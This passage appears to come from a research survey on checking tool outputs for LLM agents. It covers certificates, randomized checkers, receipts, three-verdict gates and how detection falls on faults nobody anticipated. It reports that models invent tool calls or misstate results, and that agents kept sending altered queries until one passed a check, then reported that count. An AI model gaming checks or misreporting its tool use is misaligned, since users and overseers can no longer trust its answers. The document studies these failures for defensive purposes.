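A slow update and a failed one look identical in a single read, so the verifier needs more information to distinguish them, such as the longest delay the service allows. In this example, the verifier reports a missing message as "unknown" during the first two seconds and "violated" after that. Some services guarantee only that their copies will eventually agree, so any cut-off is a guess, and a short one causes the false alarms again.

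The wrapper described above can return only success or failure to the agent, so the third verdict, "unknown", never reaches it. If every read comes back "unknown", the wrapper eventually reports failure, even though the write may have gone through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* also describes its decisions as binary when discussing future work, so it isn't clear how much the third verdict contributed to the results.

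Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RuntimeTickets*, need an "unknown" because of missing evidence, not delay. Their system controls what an agent may send out while it uses third-party add-ons. After a run, a program goes through an authenticated record of what happened and gives a verdict on each obligation:

- "violated" if the record contains a counterexample
- "supported" if there is no counterexample, the record is complete and it contains the evidence the obligation calls for
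- "unknown" in every other case

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim even when half the record is missing, but marking the claim "supported" requires the whole record. The same rule suits tool outputs. The count identity needs three counts, so if the third query times out, the verifier hasn't completed the test, even though it has found nothing wrong. Treating the timeout as a pass would let a wrong count through whenever the service was slow.

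While the agent runs, Gao and colleagues' gate blocks an action if any obligation fails and defers it if any is unknown. A deferred action goes ahead only if someone resolves the doubt, for example by asking the user.

Anyone reporting a detection rate for a verifier with three verdicts has to specify whether "unknown" counts as a flag. If it does, a verifier that always returns "unknown" detects every fault but has a false-alarm rate of 100%.

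### What the harness does with a failed check

A verdict has no effect until the harness acts on it. ToolGate discards the failed result. SilentGuard first repeats the call, in case the fault was temporary. If the second result also fails, SilentGuard withholds it if the check was exact, or adds a warning to it if the rule was mined. Panthi and Abdelfattah's verifier always leaves the result in place and attaches a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could try.

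Warnings have had mixed results. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's main experiment, the notes raised task completion on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The list of other tools apparently produced the gain, because in a later experiment a general warning without the list did no better than no warning. Dip and colleagues found that a warning barely helped with silently wrong counts. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of faulty runs with the warning and 74.0% with no verifier. The results probably differ because ToolMaze often offers another tool for the same step, while the faulty catalogue returned the same wrong count however often the agent asked.

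When the harness withheld the count, wrong answers fell to 1.7%. The agents mostly replied that they couldn't determine the number, and their correct answers under faults also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Withholding makes each false alarm more harmful, because the agent loses a good answer that it would have kept after a warning.

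## What does a certificate add, and what must still be trusted?

Most of the obligations described so far reject some wrong answers but accept others. A tool can reduce the number of wrong answers accepted by returning a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simpler program check a stated claim about the output. With a good certificate, every answer that passes is correct for that claim, so the accepted set A lies inside the correct set C.

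### An untrusted producer and a small checker

Proving that a large program is always correct is hard, but a user only needs the current answer to be right. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan therefore defined a checker that judges a program's answer to a single input. The checker may make random choices and may run the program on other inputs as well. It must meet two conditions, with a probability of error that the user can make as small as they like:

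- If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts.
- If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker rejects.

The conditions don't cover a program that handles this input correctly but has a bug elsewhere, so the checker may reject its correct answer. SilentGuard's count identity similarly rejects a correct answer when a service misreads only the follow-up query.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011), in *Certifying Algorithms*, ask the program to help. For an input x, the program returns an answer y together with a certificate w, and the checker evaluates a test W(x, y, w). Somebody has to prove, once, that

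if W(x, y, w) is true, then y is a correct answer for x.

The proof doesn't depend on the program that produced y and w, so it holds even if that program has bugs. The test should also be much simpler than the program, because otherwise the checker is just as likely to contain a bug.

Suppose a tool must decide whether a host can seat some guests at two tables so that nobody sits with a person they dislike. If the tool answers yes, the certificate is a seating plan, and the checker confirms that nobody shares a table with someone they dislike. If it answers no, the certificate can be a ring of five guests in which each dislikes the next. Neighbours in the ring need different tables, so the tables have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number of guests.

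George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the idea to programs from untrusted sources. A program's author attaches a formal proof that the program reads only the memory it is allowed to read. The receiving computer works out from the program itself what must be true for it to be safe, then checks that the attached proof proves exactly that. A valid proof about a different program therefore fails the check.

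Certificates protect against wrong answers but don't prevent false alarms, because the checker rejects a correct answer if the tool returns it with a broken certificate.

### A greatest common divisor with a certificate

An agent asks a tool for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The tool returns 21, with the coefficients −3 and 7 as a certificate. The checker makes two tests:

- Divisibility: 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22.
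- Linear sum: (−3) × 1071 + 7 × 462 = −3213 + 3234 = 21.

Divisibility shows that 21 is a common divisor of 1071 and 462. No common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both must also divide the linear sum, which is 21.

Both tests are needed. The number 7 divides both inputs but isn't their greatest common divisor. The number 42 passes the linear sum test if the tool doubles the coefficients, but it doesn't divide 1071. Together the tests exclude every wrong answer, without any assumption about how the tool went wrong.

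Suppose the tool swaps two digits and computes with 426 instead of 462. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 426 is 3, and the tool returns it with the coefficients −35 and 88. Whether the checker catches this depends on where it gets its own copy of the input.

| What happened | Second number the checker uses | Linear sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool works correctly | 462, from the request | −3,213 + 3,234 = 21 | Accepts 21 |
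| The tool misreads 462 as 426 | 426, from the tool's reply | −37,485 + 37,488 = 3 | Accepts 3, which is wrong |
| The tool misreads 462 as 426 | 462, from the request | −37,485 + 40,656 = 3,171 | Rejects 3 |
| The agent asks for 426 by mistake | 426, from the request | −37,485 + 37,488 = 3 | Accepts 3, which is wrong for the user |

A checker that takes the input from the tool's reply accepts a valid proof about the wrong pair of numbers. This mistake is easy to make because a reply that repeats its own input is convenient to check. Taking the input from the original request fixes it. In this example, only the linear sum check then exposes the error, because 3 also divides 462.

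No certificate helps when the agent itself asked for 426, because the reply is correct for that request but doesn't contain the number the user wanted.

A verifier could also quickly compute the greatest common divisor itself. Certificates are more useful when checking an answer takes much less computation than finding it, or when the verifier would otherwise rely on the same faulty library as the tool.

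### Checking a matrix product at random

Some answers are easy to check without any certificate. In the late 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test a matrix product without multiplying the matrices again. Given A, B and a claimed product C, each with n rows and n columns, the checker does the following:

1. It picks a vector x whose entries are 0 or 1, by tossing a coin for each.
2. It computes Bx and then A(Bx).
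3. It computes Cx.
4. It accepts if the two results are equal and rejects otherwise.

This takes about 3n² multiplications, whereas the schoolbook method of computing the product takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million instead of 1 billion.

A correct product always passes in exact arithmetic, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Switching the coin toss for position j changes entry i of Dx by d, whatever the other tosses were. So at most one of the two outcomes of that toss can make the entry zero and hide the error.

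If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the tool returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With x = (0, 1), the checker computes A(Bx) = (22, 50) and Cx = (22, 51), and rejects C because they differ. Of the four possible vectors with entries 0 or 1, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose this error. After k independent random choices of x, the chance of missing a wrong product is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20.

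This guarantee is much stronger than a measured detection rate, which depends on the faults included in the test. The probability comes from the checker's own random choices, so the bound holds for every wrong product, including one caused by an error that nobody anticipated.

In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) apply the Freivalds check to hardware benchmarks. Readers usually can't repeat a benchmark, and processors occasionally make silent arithmetic errors, so Alpay and Başaran store each measurement with the result of a check. Their probes have random real entries instead of zeros and ones.

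Computers round arithmetic, so even a correct product leaves a small difference between A(Bx) and Cx. Alpay and Başaran measured the relative difference on correct runs and set the tolerance at three times the largest value they saw. In one demonstration with 8 probes, the tolerance was 0.000606 and a correct product gave 0.000306. Flipping one bit in the product raised the difference to 0.00201, and the checker rejected the product. It also flagged a product the hardware had computed at a lower precision (0.00158), then accepted a more precise recomputation (0.000274).

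The tolerance weakens the claim from "C equals AB" to "C is close to AB". A flip in one of the last bits of an entry would probably pass. The 2⁻ᵏ bound now requires errors comfortably larger than the tolerance, because a random probe can make a small error look even smaller. If the hardware was already faulty during calibration, the tolerance will be too loose.

The answer also must not depend on the probes. When Alpay and Başaran fixed a probe in advance, they could construct a product that was wrong by 50% of its size and still passed. To prevent this, they derive the probe from the claimed product. Accidental faults aren't designed to evade a probe, but a checker that reuses one probe will keep missing any recurring error that the probe doesn't detect.

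### Answers that are harder to certify

Whether a convenient certificate exists often depends on the answer. Kirsch (2026), in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, describes a system that answers questions about programs, such as whether a variable can ever equal 42 at a certain line. The system translates the program in several steps into a form that a solver, software for logical problems, can handle.

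If the solver answers yes, it also supplies inputs that should make the variable equal 42. The system translates those inputs back and runs the program on them. If the variable then equals 42, the answer is right even if the solver and every translator have bugs. Only the interpreter that runs the program and a small amount of replay code need to be correct, though a bug elsewhere can still make the system miss a true "yes".

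That matters because language models wrote all of the system's code, including the interpreter, and no human reviewed it for semantic correctness. Kirsch therefore tests the interpreter against an independently produced simulator.

If the solver returns no, there is no run to replay, but the solver can supply a formal proof for a separate program to check. The solver then no longer needs to be trusted, but the proof is about the translated problem, so a translation error can still make the answer wrong. Kirsch compares translations with the original on sample runs and, for some languages, translates by two independently written routes. The paper treats agreement as supporting evidence rather than proof.

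The tumour catalogue has the same difficulty. To certify its count of 60, the service could return the identifiers of 60 samples. The checker would fetch those records and test that they are all different, come from tumours and passed quality control. That would prove there are at least 60 such samples, but not that there are no more.

This certificate would expose three of the four faults in the earlier example. If the service ignores either filter or counts "tumour-adjacent" samples, some of the records won't meet the conditions. The certificate would miss the timeout that reduced the count to 45, because all 45 samples do meet them. The sum check catches that timeout, so the two checks together would catch all four faults. They would still rely on the labels in the service's own records.

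### Receipts show that a call took place

Some systems attach evidence that looks like a certificate but supports a different claim. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tries to stop models from inventing tool calls or misreporting their results. The harness runs each call and writes a receipt containing:

- the tool's name and the time of the call
- hashes of the input and the raw output (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes)
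- the number of results and a few facts from the output, such as names or prices
- a signature made with a secret key that the model can't read

A program then compares the model's answer with the receipts. It can detect a cited call that never happened, because no receipt exists, and a misstated count, such as five emails when the tool returned three. On a benchmark of 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of them with injected errors, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of misstated counts. Checking added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

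A matching receipt does not show that the tool was right. When the catalogue fails to apply the quality filter and returns 150, the receipt records 150 and the model reports 150. Basu reports that answers labelled "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time. But all six types of injected error were mistakes the model made about its evidence, so the figure is weak evidence about answers based on wrong tool outputs.

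Even as a record of the call, a receipt protects only the fields its signature covers. According to Basu, changing the recorded number of results invalidates the signature, but the paper's signature formula omits that number and the extracted facts. A verifier could still recompute both from the raw output if it keeps a copy.

Receipts can make certificates more useful, though. In the greatest-common-divisor example, the checker needs a reliable record of the request, and a receipt's input hash lets it confirm that the harness sent 462.

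### What current systems count as accepted

A "certificate" in these systems can also be a verdict that the verifier issues, rather than data from the tool. What the verdict means depends on the rule for issuing it.

Yu (2026), in *DUALITY CERT*, presents a verifier for claims that two different theories in particle physics describe the same physics at low energies. Physicists usually can't prove such a claim, so they test quantities that ought to agree. DualityCert has 23 obligations and gives each one of five statuses:

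- certified, if the test ran and passed
- failed, if it ran and found a conflict
- unknown, if the verifier can't judge it, for example because the claim lacks optional data
- not applicable, if the test is switched off or doesn't belong to the chosen profile
- not implemented, if the program has no such test yet

A claim passes if at least one of its obligations passes and none fails. On a sample claim, 11 obligations passed and the other 12 neither passed nor failed: 6 were unknown, 4 were not applicable and 2 were not implemented. Under the same rule, a claim would also receive a certificate if only one of its 23 obligations passed and none failed.

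Yu's certificate lists every status, and Yu states that it means only that no test found an inconsistency. The risk is that a harness reads the overall verdict and ignores the list. Gao and colleagues' gate is stricter because it defers an action if any obligation is unknown. A middle course is to mark in advance which obligations must pass, much as *Agent-as-a-Verifier* marks which failures block acceptance.

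Yu also needed a separate rule in DualityCert to reject exact copies. If a model returns the first theory unchanged as its own partner, the answer is useless but passes every matching test, because all the quantities agree and none of the tests requires the theories to differ.

The verifier's main use in the paper is to let models repair broken claims. With one attempt per claim, DeepSeek-Chat obtained certificates for 8 to 17 of 145 claims, depending on the run. With up to eleven independent attempts, stopping at the first that passed, it obtained 58 to 65. These certificates do not prove the dualities. More attempts make a model more likely to find a correct repair, but also more likely to find a wrong one that passes the tests.

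*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies a decision to act on a tool output. Suppose a tool returns a risk score of 0.46 with the label "credit check", and the agent is about to approve a payment. The policy allows scores up to 0.60 after a credit check but only up to 0.52 after a sanctions screen. CAGE checks what would happen if the label were wrong and the score were off by up to 0.10.

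Either error alone would be harmless, because a score of 0.56 is acceptable after a credit check and 0.46 is acceptable after a sanctions screen. But 0.56 is too high after a sanctions screen, so CAGE sends the payment to a person for review. A verifier that tested the two errors separately would have approved the payment.

CAGE certifies that an action would be allowed for every tool return within a declared distance of the one it received, but not that the received return is correct. When CAGE could read the policy directly, it approved no action that was unsafe within that distance. It cleared 57% of decisions on card transactions and 46% on server monitoring, leaving the rest for review.

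Delattre and colleagues then injected faults into the adapter, the code that assembles the output a tool returns, to see how often the correct values stayed within the declared distance. They drew 4,000 samples for each fault.

| Fault | Share within the declared distance |
|---|---|
| Wrong source label, wrong set of rules, or an environment label that changed after the read | 100% |
| Small random changes to the numbers | 99.8% |
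| Inconsistent scaling of the numbers | 97.4% |
| Old values from a cache | About 64% |
| Values in the wrong fields | About 13–18% |
| Data from another record, because two cache entries had the same key | About 0–1% |

The certificate essentially doesn't cover the last two faults, which Delattre and colleagues leave to separate validation. In a test without that protection, colliding cache keys made 32.5% of CAGE's approvals unsafe in a finance setting and 24.4% in a server-monitoring setting.

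CAGE can be more likely to approve large errors than small ones. When a made-up score replaced the true one, CAGE approved none of the returns that were wrong by 0.10, 28% of those wrong by 0.40 and all of those wrong by 0.80. A made-up score far below the threshold still looks safe after CAGE adds its margin.

Old data causes a similar problem. On real card transactions, delays of about ten seconds let some values drift by more than 0.10. As the allowed age of the data increased, the overall rate of unsafe approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. The "certified" rate of unsafe approvals stayed at zero because it includes only errors within the declared distance.

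These experiments show what the certificate covers, but not how often it is needed. The researchers wrote most of the policies themselves. When they searched public tool registries for thresholds that depend on where a value came from, they found 31 candidates and confirmed none of them.

### The parts that still need trust

After a certificate passes, the user must still trust that the checker is correct, that the claim is worded correctly and tied to the request, and that the list of obligations is complete.

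The code that reads a checker's verdict must be trusted as well as the checker. Kirsch uses a formally verified proof checker, so the checking itself is unlikely to be wrong. The system also uses an older checker, drat-trim, which prints "s VERIFIED" for a good proof and "s NOT VERIFIED" for a bad one. An adapter that searches the output for "VERIFIED" would accept every bad proof, because the word appears in both messages. The fix has to be in the adapter, which must match the whole line and treat any other output as a failure. A test with a deliberately broken proof would reveal the defect.

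The code that prepares the checker's input must also be trusted, for the same reason. Delattre and colleagues tested a gate that accepts the source label in its input record without checking it, and they corrupted the component that builds the record. When that component flipped a field 40% of the time, the rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0 to 1.7%. The effect is small because most scores are either acceptable under both labels or unacceptable under both.

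Users must still trust the wording of the claim, because a correct proof of the wrong statement also passes. A test can also differ from what its name suggests. One obligation in DualityCert compares lists of operators by length, but an operator on one side can correspond to a longer one on the other. Yu therefore calls the comparison a proxy. A true duality could fail it, and two theories that pass may still differ.

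Binding means that the claim is about the request the agent actually made. Necula's method enforces this by having the receiving computer derive the claim from the program it is about to run. Kirsch's system only partly achieves this for C programs. It replays inputs on the compiled program, so a compiler bug could still make the answer wrong for the source code.

The obligation list matters most when a verifier accepts a claim because no obligation has failed. The greatest-common-divisor checker has two obligations, and a short proof shows that meeting both guarantees a correct answer. DualityCert has 23 obligations and no such proof exists, so even a claim that passed all of them could be false.

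## How much does detection fall on error classes nobody anticipated?

Two research groups have each tested a verifier on the errors they used to develop it and on errors that came later or from someone who hadn't seen its rules. Panthi and Abdelfattah's mined rules flagged 79.6% of the silent faults in the ToolMaze benchmark, but only about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. SilentGuard, from Dip and colleagues, withheld every wrong count caused by the faults it targets, but only 60% of those caused by new kinds of fault.

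The drop varied widely across the new kinds of error. Each verifier caught some of them about as often as the old kinds and others rarely or never, so the averages depend heavily on which kinds the test included.

### Mined rules and faults from real incidents

Panthi and Abdelfattah measured the 79.6% detection rate on ToolMaze's harder workflows, using the silent faults that the benchmark injects. The verifier had learned rules for 94.2% of the faulty outputs and flagged 84.5% of those, so most of the faults it missed were in outputs it had rules for. The paper doesn't report the counts behind these rates, so their precision is unknown.

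The false-alarm rate was 1.39% per output. In a separate test on fault-free workflows, the verifier raised 16 false warnings in 14 of 114 runs. The warnings coincided with five extra successes and five extra failures, so overall completion didn't change.

These faults count as anticipated only in a loose sense. Panthi and Abdelfattah did not write them, since they come from ToolMaze, but they developed their rules on that same benchmark. An early version that checked only schemas caught 55% of the faults, and they replaced it with learned rules that caught 80% on an easier class of workflows. For AppWorld, the simulated collection of apps, they chose faults that the schemas could express, either a missing required field or a value of the wrong type. The verifier fired in all 32 held-out runs with such a fault.

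For a harder test, Panthi and Abdelfattah used Wu's classification of 22 incidents in a working personal assistant. A fault author wrote eight kinds of fault after reading the classification, two files of clean sample outputs and the format for writing a fault. This author did not read the verifier's rules or the types of rule it can learn. Panthi and Abdelfattah then injected one fault into each of 80 ToolMaze workflows, at the tool that the benchmark's own fault would have corrupted. The tools and workflows were therefore of the same kind as in the audit, and the main difference was the faults.

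The verifier flagged 35 of 76 faults (46.1%) with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent and 34 of 75 (45.3%) with V4 Pro. These counts exclude the few workflows in which the agent never called the target tool or the tool's reply didn't suit the fault. Both agents faced the same faults in the same workflows, so the second result adds little independent evidence.

| What the fault does | Flagged, V4 Flash | Flagged, V4 Pro |
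|---|---|---|
| Passes off an empty execution as a success | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| Shifts values into the wrong fields | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Reports an out-of-date state | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Delivers an HTTP error without its cause | 3 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Delivers an error page as content | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Adds fabricated content from a polluted context | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Replaces one reference ID with another | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
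| Cuts the output off at a limit | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

(The descriptions paraphrase the short names in the paper's supplement.)

Panthi and Abdelfattah summarise the Flash results as detection of 25 of 30 faults (83%) that show up in structured values and 6 of 27 (22%) that corrupt plausible strings. The first group covers the first three rows of the table. The two groups leave out 19 of the 76 faults, 4 of which were detected, so the two figures don't combine to the overall 46%. The paper doesn't say which kinds of fault make up the 27, but this hardly matters because the five lower rows together also give 22% (10 of 46).

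Detection didn't fall on faults in structured values (83% against 79.6% in the audit). The whole drop comes from the other five kinds, where the verifier missed nearly four faults in five. The size of the drop therefore depends on which kinds the fault author happened to write. If they had written only the first three, the verifier would have appeared to generalise perfectly. The paper's abstract opens with a cached error page that an agent takes as fact, and the verifier flagged only 3 of 10 such faults.

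This was the second attempt at the experiment. After the first run, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that only 58% of the injections had hit the intended tool. Their detection count had also included warnings about other tools, and they hadn't recorded what the agents received. They discarded that run without reporting its numbers, amended the protocol and froze it. They disclose that they already knew how the first run had turned out when they did this.

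The amendment probably doesn't inflate the verifier's detection rate, because it counts only warnings about the corrupted tool. The supplement lists 11 Flash runs with a coincidental warning. Counting those as detections could have raised the rate to as much as 46 of 76, or 61%.

The warnings had no measurable effect on task completion in this experiment. With V4 Pro, the agent completed 52 of 80 workflows whether or not the verifier was running. The benchmark scored most tasks as complete despite the fault. In the runs without a verifier, the corrupted value could be traced in 61 runs for each model, and it reached a later tool call or the final answer in 12 of the Flash runs and 15 of the Pro runs. The benchmark still passed 17 of those 27 runs, so its completion score misses some of the errors the fault caused.

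Detection can fall much further than 46%. Dip and colleagues tested mined rules of the same types on silently wrong counts. The rules flagged 3.5% of the faulty runs, a smaller share than they flagged of the clean runs, so they were no better than chance.

### SilentGuard and faults written after the freeze

Dip and colleagues built AgentOrchBench, a benchmark based on a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. In its 36 counting tasks, a model must find how many records match two or three conditions, and the catalogue returns only the number. They ran the tasks with each of six target faults, such as ignoring a filter or never reporting more than 5. In these runs, SilentGuard reduced the seven open-weight models' wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%.

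After freezing the code, the researchers wrote six more kinds of fault and ran the harness without a language model. The harness sent each query, checked the reply and either released the count or withheld it. Wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5% of the tasks.

The 1.7% and 24.5% figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% is the share of runs in which an agent gave the user a wrong count after it had the chance to send other queries or give up. The 24.5% is the share of tasks in which the harness let a wrong count through.

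A fairer comparison is in the paper's appendix, which also reports a test of the harness alone on the target faults. SilentGuard withheld all 174 wrong counts in that test, reducing the rate from 80.6% of the 216 tasks to zero. On the new faults, also tested with 216 tasks, it withheld 79 of 132 wrong counts and released the other 53. By this measure, detection fell from 100% to 60%.

The perfect score partly reflects development on the same faults used for testing. An earlier version of the count check tested only the last condition in a request, so it missed cases where the service ignored a filter elsewhere in the request. It would have released a wrong count in 8.8% of the tasks. The final version tests every condition.

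For the new faults, the results differ sharply from one kind to the next:

| What the service does | Wrong counts | Of these, withheld | Correct counts | Of these, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches word stems instead of exact values | 32 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Leaves records with an empty field out of "not" queries | 0 | – | 36 | 0 |
| Loses part of the data to a timeout | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Counts some records twice because of their tags | 36 | 15 | 0 | – |
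| Skips tied records when it moves through the results | 9 | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| Uses an index that has lost some records | 35 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 79 | 84 | 43 |

Five of the six faults produced wrong counts. SilentGuard withheld every wrong count for three of those faults, 15 of 36 for double counting, and none for word stems.

The overall detection rate of 60% does not match the rate for any single fault, and it depends on which faults were tested. It would have been 79% (79 of 100) without the word-stem fault and 45% (44 of 97) without the faulty index. A margin of error that treats the 132 counts as independent would be far too narrow, because the 36 tasks with one fault mostly succeed or fail together. For predicting how SilentGuard would do on another new fault, the sample size is closer to five.

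SilentGuard also withheld 43 of the 84 correct counts (51%). All 43 came from two faults, the timeout and the skipped ties. In these cases the service was broken, but the count the agent had asked for was right and only the follow-up queries went wrong. By the paper's figures, SilentGuard also withheld 36 of the 42 correct counts under the target faults, because one of those faults corrupts only queries containing "not". The check raised no false alarms in this test when the service had no fault.

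Detection was lower on the new faults, but broken services caused no fewer false alarms. A user might not mind losing a correct number from a broken service, but these losses should still be counted. The researchers who wrote the new faults knew how the check worked, while the person who wrote the incident-based faults did not.

### Lists and live services

Agents' results on design-stage faults and later ones can be compared on tasks that ask for a list of record IDs. Dip and colleagues gave the seven open-weight models 30 such tasks, with six faults from the design stage and five written later. The five later faults were the new ones described above, excluding the "not" fault.

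| | Wrong lists, no verifier | Wrong lists, SilentGuard | Correct lists, no verifier | Correct lists, SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults from the design stage | 49.3% | 9.1% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| Faults written later | 37.8% | 11.5% | 56.7% | 7.1% |

SilentGuard removed about 82% of the wrong lists under the old faults and 70% under the new ones, a smaller drop than with counts. But it became much less useful, because under the new faults it prevented about 26 wrong lists per 100 runs while the user lost about 50 correct ones.

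Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an answer of "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs λ points. SilentGuard then comes out ahead of no verifier when λ is greater than

(correct lists lost) / (wrong lists avoided) = 49.6 / 26.3 ≈ 1.9.

For the faults SilentGuard's designers worked with, the threshold is about 0.6. If a wrong list does as much harm as a correct list does good, an application would be better off with SilentGuard under those faults but worse off with it under faults the designers didn't work with.

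New services aren't always harder, however. In the experiment on nine real public APIs whose documentation misnamed a filter, agents with SilentGuard gave wrong counts in 38.6% of runs on the four services chosen before the method was frozen, and in 7.4% on the five added later. The type of interface mattered more than whether the developers had seen the service. Three of the first four services take their filters inside a query string, which the parameter check can't read, and only one of the later five does.

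In a replay of 60 of the remaining wrong answers from services with query strings, the count check would have caught 8. In 14 of the others, the agent had dropped one of the conditions altogether, and in 38 it had written a different query that the service answered consistently. Agents made these errors by themselves after getting one wrong filter name. The detection rate is far below the 100% on target faults, though these cases were harder because they had already got past SilentGuard's other checks.

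The researchers also tested four of the six target faults on a second simulated service, which handles retail orders. There, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 78.6% to 11.0%, leaving more errors than on the original catalogue. But the models got only 36.2% of these tasks right even without any fault or verifier, so many of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with detection.

### Detecting a fault and preventing a wrong answer

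A flag protects the user only if it leads to some action. On the target faults, 70.1% of answers were still wrong when the count check gave a warning, compared with 1.7% when the count was withheld. Dip and colleagues ran several more experiments to find out why the warning helped so little.

The agents did react to the warnings. With an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. They seem to have assumed the user wanted a number.

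When a short addition to the prompt allowed the agent to answer that the count cannot be determined, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. The rate with this addition ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Without the check, a prompt that allowed this answer had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were wrong.

Another experiment used a language model as a judge of each count. The researchers varied what the judge could see and what happened when it called a count suspect. The share of wrong answers was:

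| | The agent gets the verdict as advice | The harness withholds suspect counts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge sees only the request and the reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The judge also sees the follow-up counts | 71.2% | 6.1% |

To prevent many wrong answers, the judge must both recognize wrong counts and withhold them, because the agent can ignore a warning. With the follow-up counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs and 13.9% of the clean ones, which is decent detection by the usual measure. But when the agent received the flags only as advice, wrong answers fell by less than three percentage points.

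Stronger models don't reliably solve this. Dip and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three GPT-5.6 models:

| Model | No verifier | Warning | Warning and permission to say "unknown" | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
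| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol had the worst results without warnings, but mostly followed them when they were given. Terra improved only a little with warnings, and Luna did slightly worse. The three models' accuracy on fault-free tasks also fell from 92.1% to 71.8% in the warning condition, but was 98.1% with withholding. It isn't clear why accuracy fell, since the count check shouldn't fire on a working service. The researchers ran these tests on a company platform and can't release the logs, so others can't investigate.

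How the harness handles a count that fails the check also affects how many answers are wrong. One variant rejected any final answer that hadn't passed the check but left the failed count visible. With this variant, 8.8% of the open-weight models' answers were still wrong, and 24.8% of the worst model's. In about half of the wrong answers (130 of 266), the agent kept sending different queries until one passed, then reported that count even though it answered a different question. SilentGuard removes the failed count, and only 13 of its 52 wrong answers arose this way.

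The drawback of withholding is that the user gets no number. Dip and colleagues estimate the tradeoff for a service on which a quarter of calls are faulty. Without a verifier, agents would answer 90% of tasks and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard they would answer 67%, with 3.3% wrong.

All these comparisons use the target faults, which the check nearly always catches. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts under the new faults because its check missed them, so they would have reached the agent however the harness responded to failed checks, whether by warning, blocking or something else.

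### Repairs marked as verified

Dip and colleagues also tried to give the user a number instead of "unknown". When a count fails the check, their auto-repair version recomputes it in other ways. If one of the new results passes its own check, the harness releases it and marks it as verified.

Auto-repair worked well on the target faults. Agents gave the correct count in 57.3% of the runs, compared with 2.4% when the harness just withheld the failed count. Wrong answers rose only from 1.7% to 3.0%. Someone who saw only these results would probably choose auto-repair.

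With the harness alone, auto-repair replaced 87 counts on the new faults, and 49 of the replacements were wrong. All 49 were marked "verified". The check also missed 53 wrong counts, so auto-repair released 102 wrong counts in total, almost twice as many as SilentGuard.

The results again depended on the fault. When the service skipped tied records, auto-repair returned the correct count in all 36 tasks. When the index had lost some records, auto-repair found no acceptable replacement and withheld 35 counts. It did worst on the timeout, where the number of wrong counts rose from 20 to 34 out of 36. At least 14 correct counts therefore became wrong, and each looked more trustworthy than before.

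A repair searches for a number that passes the check. If the check misses some errors, the search can return a wrong number that passes, much as repeated attempts in Yu's DualityCert can produce a wrong theory that passes its tests. The mark means that the new count passed, which for these faults was little evidence that it was correct.

Under the scoring rule from the list tasks, SilentGuard beats auto-repair on the target faults only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about 44 times the credit for a correct one. On the new faults, auto-repair returns 38 more correct counts and 49 more wrong ones, so the threshold falls to 38/49, or about 0.8. For almost any realistic penalty, testing only on the target faults would therefore favor auto-repair, even though SilentGuard scores higher on the new faults.

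Training a model to do the repair had the same weakness. The researchers trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, to respond to the harness's warnings, using a dropped filter as the only fault. On five other kinds of fault, the version trained to refuse gave wrong answers 6.7% of the time, while the version trained to repair gave wrong answers 45.3% of the time. In a second test, which used random sampling and two of the five faults, the repair version was wrong 90.0% of the time. Without this training, the model was wrong about 73% of the time in both tests. Refusing seems to carry over to new faults better than repairing, probably because the model can refuse without knowing what went wrong.

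### Monitors of actions and audits of tools

Two other studies are less directly relevant because neither tests a runtime verifier of tool outputs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions. Its five obligations require approval before risky kinds of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The study replayed recorded runs through a monitor without running any agent.

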